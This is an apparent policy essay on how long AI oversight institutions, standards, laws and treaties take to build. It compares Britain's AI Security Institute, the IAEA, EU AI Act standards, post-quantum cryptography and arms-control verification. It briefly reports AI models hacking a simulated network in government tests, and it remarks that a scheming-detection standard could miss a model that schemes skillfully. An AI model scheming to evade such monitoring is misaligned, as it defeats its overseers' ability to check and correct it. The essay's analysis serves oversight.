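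Several of these steps can overlap. Ministers can announce a mandate and a budget on the same day, recruiters can hire while lawyers draft a bill, and staff can start with whatever companies agree to show them. The track record is the hardest step to speed up, because it consists of findings that turned out to be right. The institution can't start building one until it has some access, and each finding takes time to confirm.

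One step may achieve little if the others lag far behind. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026) recalled the country's early laws to protect children in mills. They did little good because the state had nobody to enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. In AI, Britain has had the opposite problem, with inspectors but no laws for them to enforce.

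### Britain's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. That spring the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. He later wrote that the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier models when he arrived. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would replace the taskforce. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

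The institute hired quickly. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, thirteen months after the first announcement, and more than a hundred by October 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. Its annual budget helped, at about eight times the $10 million that its American counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

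Access to models took somewhat longer. At Bletchley the leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but the agreement wasn't binding. According to Computer Weekly, members of Parliament worried in 2024 about reports that the institute couldn't get some models in time. In June 2024, fourteen months after the taskforce was announced, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after giving it to the institute to test. More companies followed, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 advanced systems over two years. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

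Three months later the access stopped. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them, and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems first. The White House then reversed its request, as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October. The same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

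Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between press reports of the request and press reports of its reversal, but the real gap was probably longer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Models now improve so quickly that a gap of even a few weeks can mean the institute first sees a model after others have begun to use it.

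The institute had no legal power to deal with any of this. In its reply to a parliamentary committee, the government had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

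By November 2026 little had changed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The institute has no legal right to see a model, and nobody has a specific power to restrict or halt a model's release. Companies don't have to report incidents or have their safety claims independently verified. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company decides. Ministers said in October that they would legislate wherever necessary, but so far they are only exploring changes to a cyber security bill.

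New legislation might not have helped much in September. The companies that make most of the leading models are based in the United States and China. Parliament could forbid them to sell an untested model in Britain, but a ban on sales wouldn't cover models that a company kept for its own use. Parliament also couldn't make an American company hand over a model against the American government's wishes. The institute's access therefore depends on relations with Washington as well as on British law.

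The institute can do a great deal when it has access. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engineers had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, which only the developer can arrange. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

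Experts had spent five months building Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute expected it to hold out "for a lot longer". If a harder network also takes five months to build, the institute will have no test that can tell the strongest models apart until about May 2027, unless it started building one before it knew one would be needed. Staff and money therefore let the institute build tests, but it has to keep building new ones before models solve the existing ones.

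### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, acquired its powers over more than four decades. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the proposal separately from a ban on nuclear weapons. A conference of more than eighty states approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

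That was three years and seven months after the speech. Britain's institute took the same time to go from its first announcement to the December tests. By then it had staff, experience and published findings, whereas the IAEA, after the same interval, had only just come into existence. But the IAEA began with a treaty, which the institute still lacks.

The IAEA's early inspections covered only particular reactors and materials, mostly where a supplier or customer had agreed to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, widened the agency's rights by obliging members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Negotiators then wrote the model agreement for these "comprehensive safeguards" in less than a year. The IAEA's board approved it in 1971, and the first such agreement, with Finland, took effect in February 1972.

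Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards too, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material while it secretly worked on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site they visited. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers there. In practice, the ordinary agreements had limited them to checking what a government declared.

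In 1993 the agency started a programme to fix this. It divided the improvements into those it could make under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited, and those that needed new powers. In 1995 the board endorsed the first group. The rest took until May 1997, when the board approved a model "additional protocol" that lets inspectors visit more places and obliges governments to tell them more. Each state still has to accept the protocol. Iran signed one in 2003 but had not ratified it twenty years later.

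| Step | AI Security Institute | Years from the start | IAEA | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mandate | April 2023 | 0 | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| First tests or inspections | By June 2024 | About 1 | Early 1960s | About 8 |
| General legal right to inspect | None by December 2026 | – | First agreement in February 1972 | 18 |
| Stronger right to look for hidden activity | None by December 2026 | – | Model approved in May 1997 | 43 |

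Giving inspectors stronger rights need not take 43 years. For most of that time nobody was trying to do it, and when states did agree on the aim, their lawyers worked quickly. Passing a national law also requires far fewer people to agree than a treaty does, and in an emergency a parliament can do it in days. The six years between the discovery in Iraq and the protocol are more worrying, because new authority took that long even though the failure was public, hardly anyone defended the old rules, and the agency already had experienced inspectors.

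A long record doesn't guarantee that governments will listen either. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own investigators later confirmed the agency was right.

### Access by contract

An institution can ask an AI company for access by contract instead of waiting for a law. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its employees have. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works inside the company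 on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These contracts gave outsiders a closer view than Britain's institute has obtained in three and a half years, and no parliament had to vote on them. They also cover more than testing before release. Evaluators inside a company can ask how it uses models it never intends to sell, which matters more as companies keep stronger models to themselves.

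Contracts with outside evaluators are quick because only two parties need to agree, but they are weak for the same reason. A developer with something to hide can refuse to sign. A company that does sign chooses its evaluators and what they may look at, and it can let the agreement lapse. It can also keep much of their evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research. METR can only publish its findings, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't dismiss them.

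A contract that gives evaluators access to an AI company can improve a later law and perhaps speed it up. The IAEA inspected individual reactors by agreement for years before it had a general right to inspect, so the drafters of its comprehensive rules knew how inspections worked in practice. Evaluators who have worked inside an AI company will know which records to request and which redactions hide too much. They can start learning this now, while lawmakers decide whether to act.

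### Scientific panels

Some institutions, such as scientific panels, need no access to secrets. These panels review published research and tell governments how far researchers agree. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. It finished its first report in August 1990, 21 months after its first meeting, and states drew on it to negotiate the 1992 UN climate convention.

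The IPCC could work so fast because climate scientists had been building up results for decades, and universities and national laboratories already paid them. Its later reports took much longer, with the sixth round running from 2015 to 2023. Part of the time goes on the summaries, which government delegates approve line by line. This is tedious, but it makes it hard for governments to dismiss the report afterwards.

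The UN is setting up a panel for AI similar to the IPCC. Member states called for one in September 2024, and the General Assembly set out the terms in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Getting from the decision in principle to a list of members took 17 months, nearly as long as the IPCC took to write a report. The panel is to report every year, starting with a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, because a seven-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI.

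The American vote against appointing the AI panel is a bigger handicap than the panel's slow start. The Reagan administration had wanted a climate panel in which governments took part, which helped give the IPCC standing in Washington. The AI panel lacks that support, and it has to persuade the country with the most advanced AI companies. It also depends on published research, while those companies hold much of the important evidence about AI internally.

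The *International AI Safety Report*, a less official project, moved faster. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it in November 2023 and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Britain's institute supplied the secretariat, so nobody had to build an organisation first. About thirty countries nominated advisers, but governments didn't have to approve the text, so they got the report much sooner and can also ignore it more easily.

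### How the American centre lost capacity

Institutions can also shrink, and when they do, they lose the skills and trust they have built up. The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in November 2023, at the same time as Britain announced its own. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the institute's director left the following month. In June the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more weight on national security and American competitiveness.

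The centre's problems worsened in 2026. The administration hired a new director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings about AI systems. In October the White House was planning to take direct charge of three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

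By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent director. ABC News reports that its officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. If the centre gains influence in private but publishes nothing, outsiders will have no way to judge its work.

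The change of government in 2025 explains only part of this, because the fastest turnover came more than a year later under the same president. A new government also doesn't always do such damage, since Britain's institute has kept growing under three prime ministers from two parties. It had far more money and staff than the American centre, which was small enough for a few departures to cripple it. British governments could also boast of their institute as a national success.

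A bill that a House of Representatives committee advanced in June 2026 might give the centre more protection by writing it into statute and authorising its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If it became law, a president would find it harder to abolish the centre but could still leave the director's post empty, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Judging by Britain's experience, a later government could hire a few dozen technical staff in about a year, but it couldn't go back to test the models the centre had missed, or to publish findings at the time that would have shown whether the centre's judgement was sound.

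## Technical standards and laws

Even a testing institute with full legal powers needs rules to test models against. Laws on technology usually state their requirements in general terms. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires AI systems used in hiring, policing and other "high-risk" areas to be accurate and secure, but it doesn't specify how accurate they must be or how companies should check. Technical standards fill in these details. A rule protects people only after lawmakers pass the law, experts write the standard and companies change their practices, and each step has its own lead time.

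### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That June, CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. The table shows the stages a standard goes through, with the dates for EN 18286, the first standard the committee finished for the Act.

| Stage | What happens | EN 18286 |
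|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards and lists the legal requirements they should cover | May 2023 |
| Drafting | A working group of experts negotiates a text | Agreed in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | Closed in January 2026 |
| Formal vote and adoption | National bodies accept or reject the final text, which CEN and CENELEC then publish | Adopted in July 2026 |
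| Assessment and citation | The Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | October 2026 |

A standard gains legal force once it is cited. According to the European Commission, the law then presumes that a company following the standard complies, so an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. That was 41 months after the request, and drafting took 29 of those months. The standard covers only how a company organises its quality control. After EN 18286 came out, Luxembourg's government website Portail Qualité still listed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development.

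The original deadline for all the requested standards was April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee to national officials, gives a revised deadline of August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply that month, so companies would have had no time to adopt even a standard that met the new deadline.

The presentation attributes the delay partly to the many experts who joined the committee but had never drafted a standard. The Commission instead blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee's work. Both explanations can be true. About 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, but few people anywhere know both AI and how to write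 standards, and those few had to spend time teaching the others, as Brooks would expect.

The experts drafting the risk management standard also had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its text. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the EU had asked for standards in areas where there was no established practice to write down. But he also shows that such delays are common in much older industries. The revision of Europe's cement standard, for example, had gone on for more than a decade.

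### The emergency measures of October 2025

In autumn 2025 the technical board that supervises CEN and CENELEC's work tried to speed up work on AI standards. It first froze proposals for AI standards that the Commission hadn't requested, so that experts would concentrate on the late ones. In mid-October it adopted the measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, which set a target of the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts and show them to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry vote on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version.

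The Commission also moved its own assessment of each draft to before the enquiry, when mistakes are easier to fix. That autumn it found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

A formal vote normally lasts about eight weeks, so skipping it saves a few months at most, including time to prepare the final text. Most of the delay was in drafting, and the small group was the main attempt to speed that up. Leaders of several of the standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the drafts to a small group of handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

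*Speed vs Safety* (2025), an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the fast-tracked drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement had been hardest to reach. Supporters of the measures pointed out that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. This is a fair reply to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about quality, because a standard could still be published with a flaw that someone had found during the enquiry.

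So far the measures have produced little. EN 18286 wasn't one of the six drafts, because its working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October, the day the board's meeting began. With less than a month of 2026 left, most of the other standards will probably miss the target.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies meet the high-risk duties only once the standards and other help were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that duties for AI in areas such as hiring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

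EU governments gave final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act but only eight months to postpone part of it.

The duties could have applied without the standards, but companies would have had to show compliance in some other way, which Smith says is more complex and costly. The law was delayed because lawmakers chose to wait for the standards. A legislature that can't wait that long could write the most important duties clearly enough to apply without standards. Standards could then make compliance easier later.

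The postponement also gives companies time to adopt the standards. They have nearly 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the first duties, but each month of delay to the other standards leaves one month less to adopt them.

### Faster rules

The high-risk duties depend mostly on what people use an AI system for. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, which the EU explained through a voluntary code of practice. Drafting of the code began in September 2024, the final text appeared in July 2025, and the duties applied from August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from August 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

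The code was written quickly even though nearly 1,000 people took part, far more than attended the standards committee's meetings. This was partly because thirteen independent experts led the drafting and decided what went into the text, while everyone else could only comment. The Act also set a deadline of May 2025, which the drafters missed by about ten weeks. Several leading companies had already published policies for managing dangerous abilities in their models, so the drafters could build on those.

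A voluntary code has limits. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Following the code also doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that following a cited standard does.

California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, followed a vetoed bill. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, have outside auditors check their compliance, and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to expand a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

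SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't have to hire auditors or meet any particular safety standard. Most had already promised to publish such policies, so complying took little time. Anthropic supported the bill, and other companies opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047.

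Public anger did most to speed up the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused an outcry by making such images of women and children. EU lawmakers added a ban to the amendment they were already negotiating to postpone the high-risk duties. Hardly anyone was willing to defend the apps, and the ban needed no new procedure because the Act already listed forbidden practices. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, has applied since 2 December 2026.

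| Rule | Starting point | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 |
| SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| Nudification ban | Public outcry, January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 |
| Code of practice | Start of drafting, September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 |

SB 53 took only twelve months if counted from its own introduction in January 2025. The longer figure, counted from the first bill, is more useful to a planner because that bill had already produced much of the text, the supporters and the arguments. Drafting a bill or emergency legal powers before anyone is ready to pass them can save a lot of time later. A public outcry can't be scheduled, and it helps only those who have a bill to attach their proposal to.

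These examples make legislation look faster than it usually is, because they leave out bills that never passed. SB 53 and the nudification ban also passed quickly partly because they required little that was new or because few people objected. A law requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before they train it would require much that is new, and many people would object to it.

### Replacing public-key cryptography

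Adopting a standard can take longer than writing it. Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one yet, but in December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements for the current methods.

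Teams sent in 82 proposals, and NIST accepted 69. It published these, invited everyone to attack them, and narrowed the list over several rounds. The first three standards came out in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call for proposals.

Much of that time was useful because it let researchers find weaknesses in the candidates. In 2020 NIST named seven finalists, including Rainbow, a method for digital signatures. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for one version of Rainbow in a weekend. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for exchanging keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen its standards in 2020, it might have included Rainbow.

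A standard offers no protection until people use it. Browsers and large websites could switch quickly, because a few companies control them and can update them automatically. Other organisations first have to find where they use the old methods, then update the systems that issue digital certificates and decide what to do with equipment that can't be updated. The American government originally gave its agencies until 2035, up to eleven years after the standards came out. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order in 2026 moved the deadline to 2030, and that Google had set itself a target of 2029.

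A purchasing rule doesn't affect equipment already in use. From 1 January 2027, anything new that the US government buys for its national security systems must use the new cryptography. But if an agency bought a control device in 2026 that can't be updated and should last 15 years, the device will use the old cryptography until 2041 unless the agency pays to replace it early. A purchasing rule costs little and keeps the amount of outdated equipment from growing, so it makes sense to introduce one long before the deadline for replacing everything.

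Eavesdroppers can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Information that must stay secret for twenty years therefore needs protection long before such a computer exists. Mosca's inequality gives a rule for when to start migrating to quantum-resistant encryption.

### The weaknesses that AI found

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and operators of national security systems, and their suppliers, to move faster. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained part of the reason in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's new standards.

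The two companies had planned to finish replacing their own cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical systems. If they succeed, much of the original lead time was due to their priorities, like the idle time in the oil and gas projects. But both are young companies that run mostly modern software. An electricity company with thirty-year-old control equipment can't move that fast, and operators of critical infrastructure often have less money and fewer specialists for the work.

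Otto reports no change to the 2030 federal deadline, but the case for meeting it early is now stronger. Planners could watch for quantum computers, because engineers have to build bigger ones before the machines can break anything. A mathematical weakness gives less warning, since anyone who finds it may be able to exploit it with existing computers. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. Both companies are withholding their methods, which makes sense while most systems remain exposed, but it leaves everyone else unable to judge how much time remains.

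The security of the new standards has also become slightly less certain. Days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published separate results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards from 2024. The results allow no practical attack, but Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST had prepared for such a weakness by pursuing several approaches in parallel. The third standard, for signatures, uses different mathematics, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup for exchanging keys.

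An organisation that is about to replace its cryptography has reason to make the next replacement easier. Otto reports that the NSA's advisory treats being able to switch methods as at least as important as the strength of the method. Building systems this way takes extra work now, but it would shorten the lead time if one of the new standards failed. Moving too quickly is also risky, and Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

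### Speed, quality and legitimacy

Critics had attacked the legitimacy of the European standards committee's slower process before anyone tried to speed it up, although the objectors on the committee assumed it was more legitimate than the faster one. In July 2025, three months before the emergency measures, someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public couldn't find out who its members were or read its minutes. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission but asked it for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

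A long process can even favour the powerful, because they can pay people to attend meetings for years. In a presentation to standards officials, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Thirty-four national bodies cast the votes, and the unions don't have an expert to send to each one. A shorter process could be fairer than the old one if it had published minutes, paid places for unions and consumer groups, and an enquiry whose comments the drafters must answer. The emergency measures shortened the process without adding those safeguards.

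Writing the code of practice quickly made it less clear. One of its commitments requires companies to divide responsibility for managing serious risks among their staff. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out how companies should interpret this. Digital Policy Alert reports that in February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's own guidelines. These faults are fairly easy to correct, because the Commission can explain or revise a document that applies to a small number of companies. Even during the year in which it was unclear, the code was much better than nothing.

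A mistake in a cryptographic standard is much more serious, because manufacturers build the method into billions of devices. NIST's caution was worth the time for this reason and because hundreds of experts were using that time to look for faults. Extra months help much less when a draft is waiting for a meeting, or when its drafters are repeating an argument that no evidence can settle.

AI could shorten the search for faults in proposed cryptographic methods. Its discoveries in 2026 suggest that models could attack a method far more thoroughly in a few months than people could, so the next competition might take less time than the last one, which took nearly eight years. AI safety standards are harder to test this way. A cryptographer can prove that a method is broken by recovering the key, but a standard for detecting scheming could miss a model that schemes skillfully without anyone noticing.

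## International agreements and the trust behind them

If two countries would each limit their most powerful AI only if the other did the same, they need an agreement, because a technical standard or a national law can't bind a rival state. First, both governments have to recognise the danger, and their experts have to meet and find a way to check compliance. Diplomats then negotiate a text, each country ratifies it, and inspectors start work. The negotiation gets most of the attention, but its last round can take as little as ten days if the earlier steps are complete.

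### How long four treaties took

The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out substances that destroy the ozone layer. In the table, the final stretch runs from the start of the last talks, or from the draft that became the treaty, until the negotiators finished.

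| Step | Partial Test Ban | INF | Chemical weapons | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger on the agenda | May 1955 | December 1979 | August 1968 | June 1974 |
| First expert or preparatory talks | July 1958 | October 1980 | Late 1970s | March 1977 |
| Way to verify | Avoided by leaving out underground tests | Agreed in principle, October 1986 to July 1987 | US–Soviet trial agreed in September 1989 | States report their own figures |
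| Formal negotiation | October 1958 to July 1963 | November 1981 to December 1987 | March 1980 to September 1992 | January 1982 to September 1987 |
| Final stretch | 10 days | 9 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| In force | October 1963 | June 1988 | April 1997 | January 1989 |
| First inspections | None | July 1988 | June 1997 | None |

The last round of the test ban talks was quick because years of discussion had already removed much of the disagreement, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Diplomats then argued for years about who would inspect suspicious tremors (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

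In July 1963 the negotiators set that problem aside by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. States could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The United States had suggested a ban of this kind as early as 1959. Kimball and Boese (2003) point out in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that the drawback was three more decades of underground testing.

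The INF negotiators also had the main idea long before they could agree on it. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. Two years later the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out. The talks stopped for almost sixteen months, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. They resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In October 1986 he accepted on-site inspection in principle, and the following February he stopped insisting that the United States also accept limits on missile defence. The two sides signed in December 1987. More money or staff could not have produced a Soviet leader willing to make these concessions in 1982.

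The chemical weapons treaty took longest, partly because it covers civilian chemical plants as well as armies and because dozens of governments had to agree. According to FCDO (2022), a blog by Britain's foreign ministry, the text was ready in 1992 after some twenty years of discussion, and a commission then spent four years building the inspection organisation. The treaty also needed 65 ratifications to take effect.

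The diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 had a decade of research and an existing treaty to build on. Chemists had warned about ozone loss in 1974, and a UN working group had begun drafting an agreement in 1982. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised to study the ozone layer and share data but accepted no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the convention. It required only a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals, but it included a procedure for tightening the limits, which the parties used in 1990 to agree on a complete phase-out by 2000.

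A modest first limit with a procedure for tightening it could also suit AI. But no government thought the chemicals would give it power over its rivals, and only a few companies made most of them.

These four treaties all took effect, so they show how long success takes but not how likely it is. Negotiators finished a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, and thirty years later it still isn't in force.

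### A text in five weeks, a treaty after sixteen years

The United States and the Soviet Union finished negotiating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, before both had accepted a way to verify it. Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, describes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* how the two sides wrote it in Moscow in five weeks in 1974.

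The American and Soviet negotiators had a summit to aim for and clear instructions from their leaders. They held nine formal meetings in the first ten days, and scientists from either side could walk up to a blackboard during a meeting to argue a point. When peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for digging canals and putting out oil fires, threatened to block a deal, three negotiators agreed late one night to leave them for a separate treaty, and both governments readily accepted. Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, but the treaty took effect only on 11 December 1990.

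It stalled because people in Washington accused the Soviet Union of cheating. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismographs, using a relation of roughly this form:

*m* = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*Y*)

Here *m* is the magnitude of the tremor and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The slope *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rock. The Soviet test site had harder rock than the American one, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal there. If analysts use a value of *a* that is 0.3 too low, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 100-kiloton test would then look like an illegal 250-kiloton test.

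British seismologists allowed for the difference in rock and got lower figures, but Ifft writes that the argument lasted for years before Washington accepted that the British were right. Nobody has yet established whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit. The negotiators had foreseen the problem and agreed to exchange data on past tests and local geology, which would have made the estimates much more accurate. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and suspicions that the data could have settled were preventing ratification.

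### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments solved this problem by measuring each other's explosions before ratifying anything. In July 1986 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to compare methods. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try the methods on real nuclear tests, one in each country.

The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's power with a cable in a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a more powerful explosion crushes it faster. The Soviet Union preferred distant seismographs, partly because CORRTEX brought foreigners close to its weapons. American officials replied that seismographs could be wrong by as much as 100%. The experiment used both methods at both sites, so neither side had to concede the argument before the experiment began.

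Soviet technicians were working in Nevada by April 1988, before their government had signed the agreement on the experiment. The bombs went off in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, on 14 September. Each side also gave the other rock samples from its site and the yields of five earlier tests, which seismologists need to correct *a*. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million, which was little for a nuclear power.

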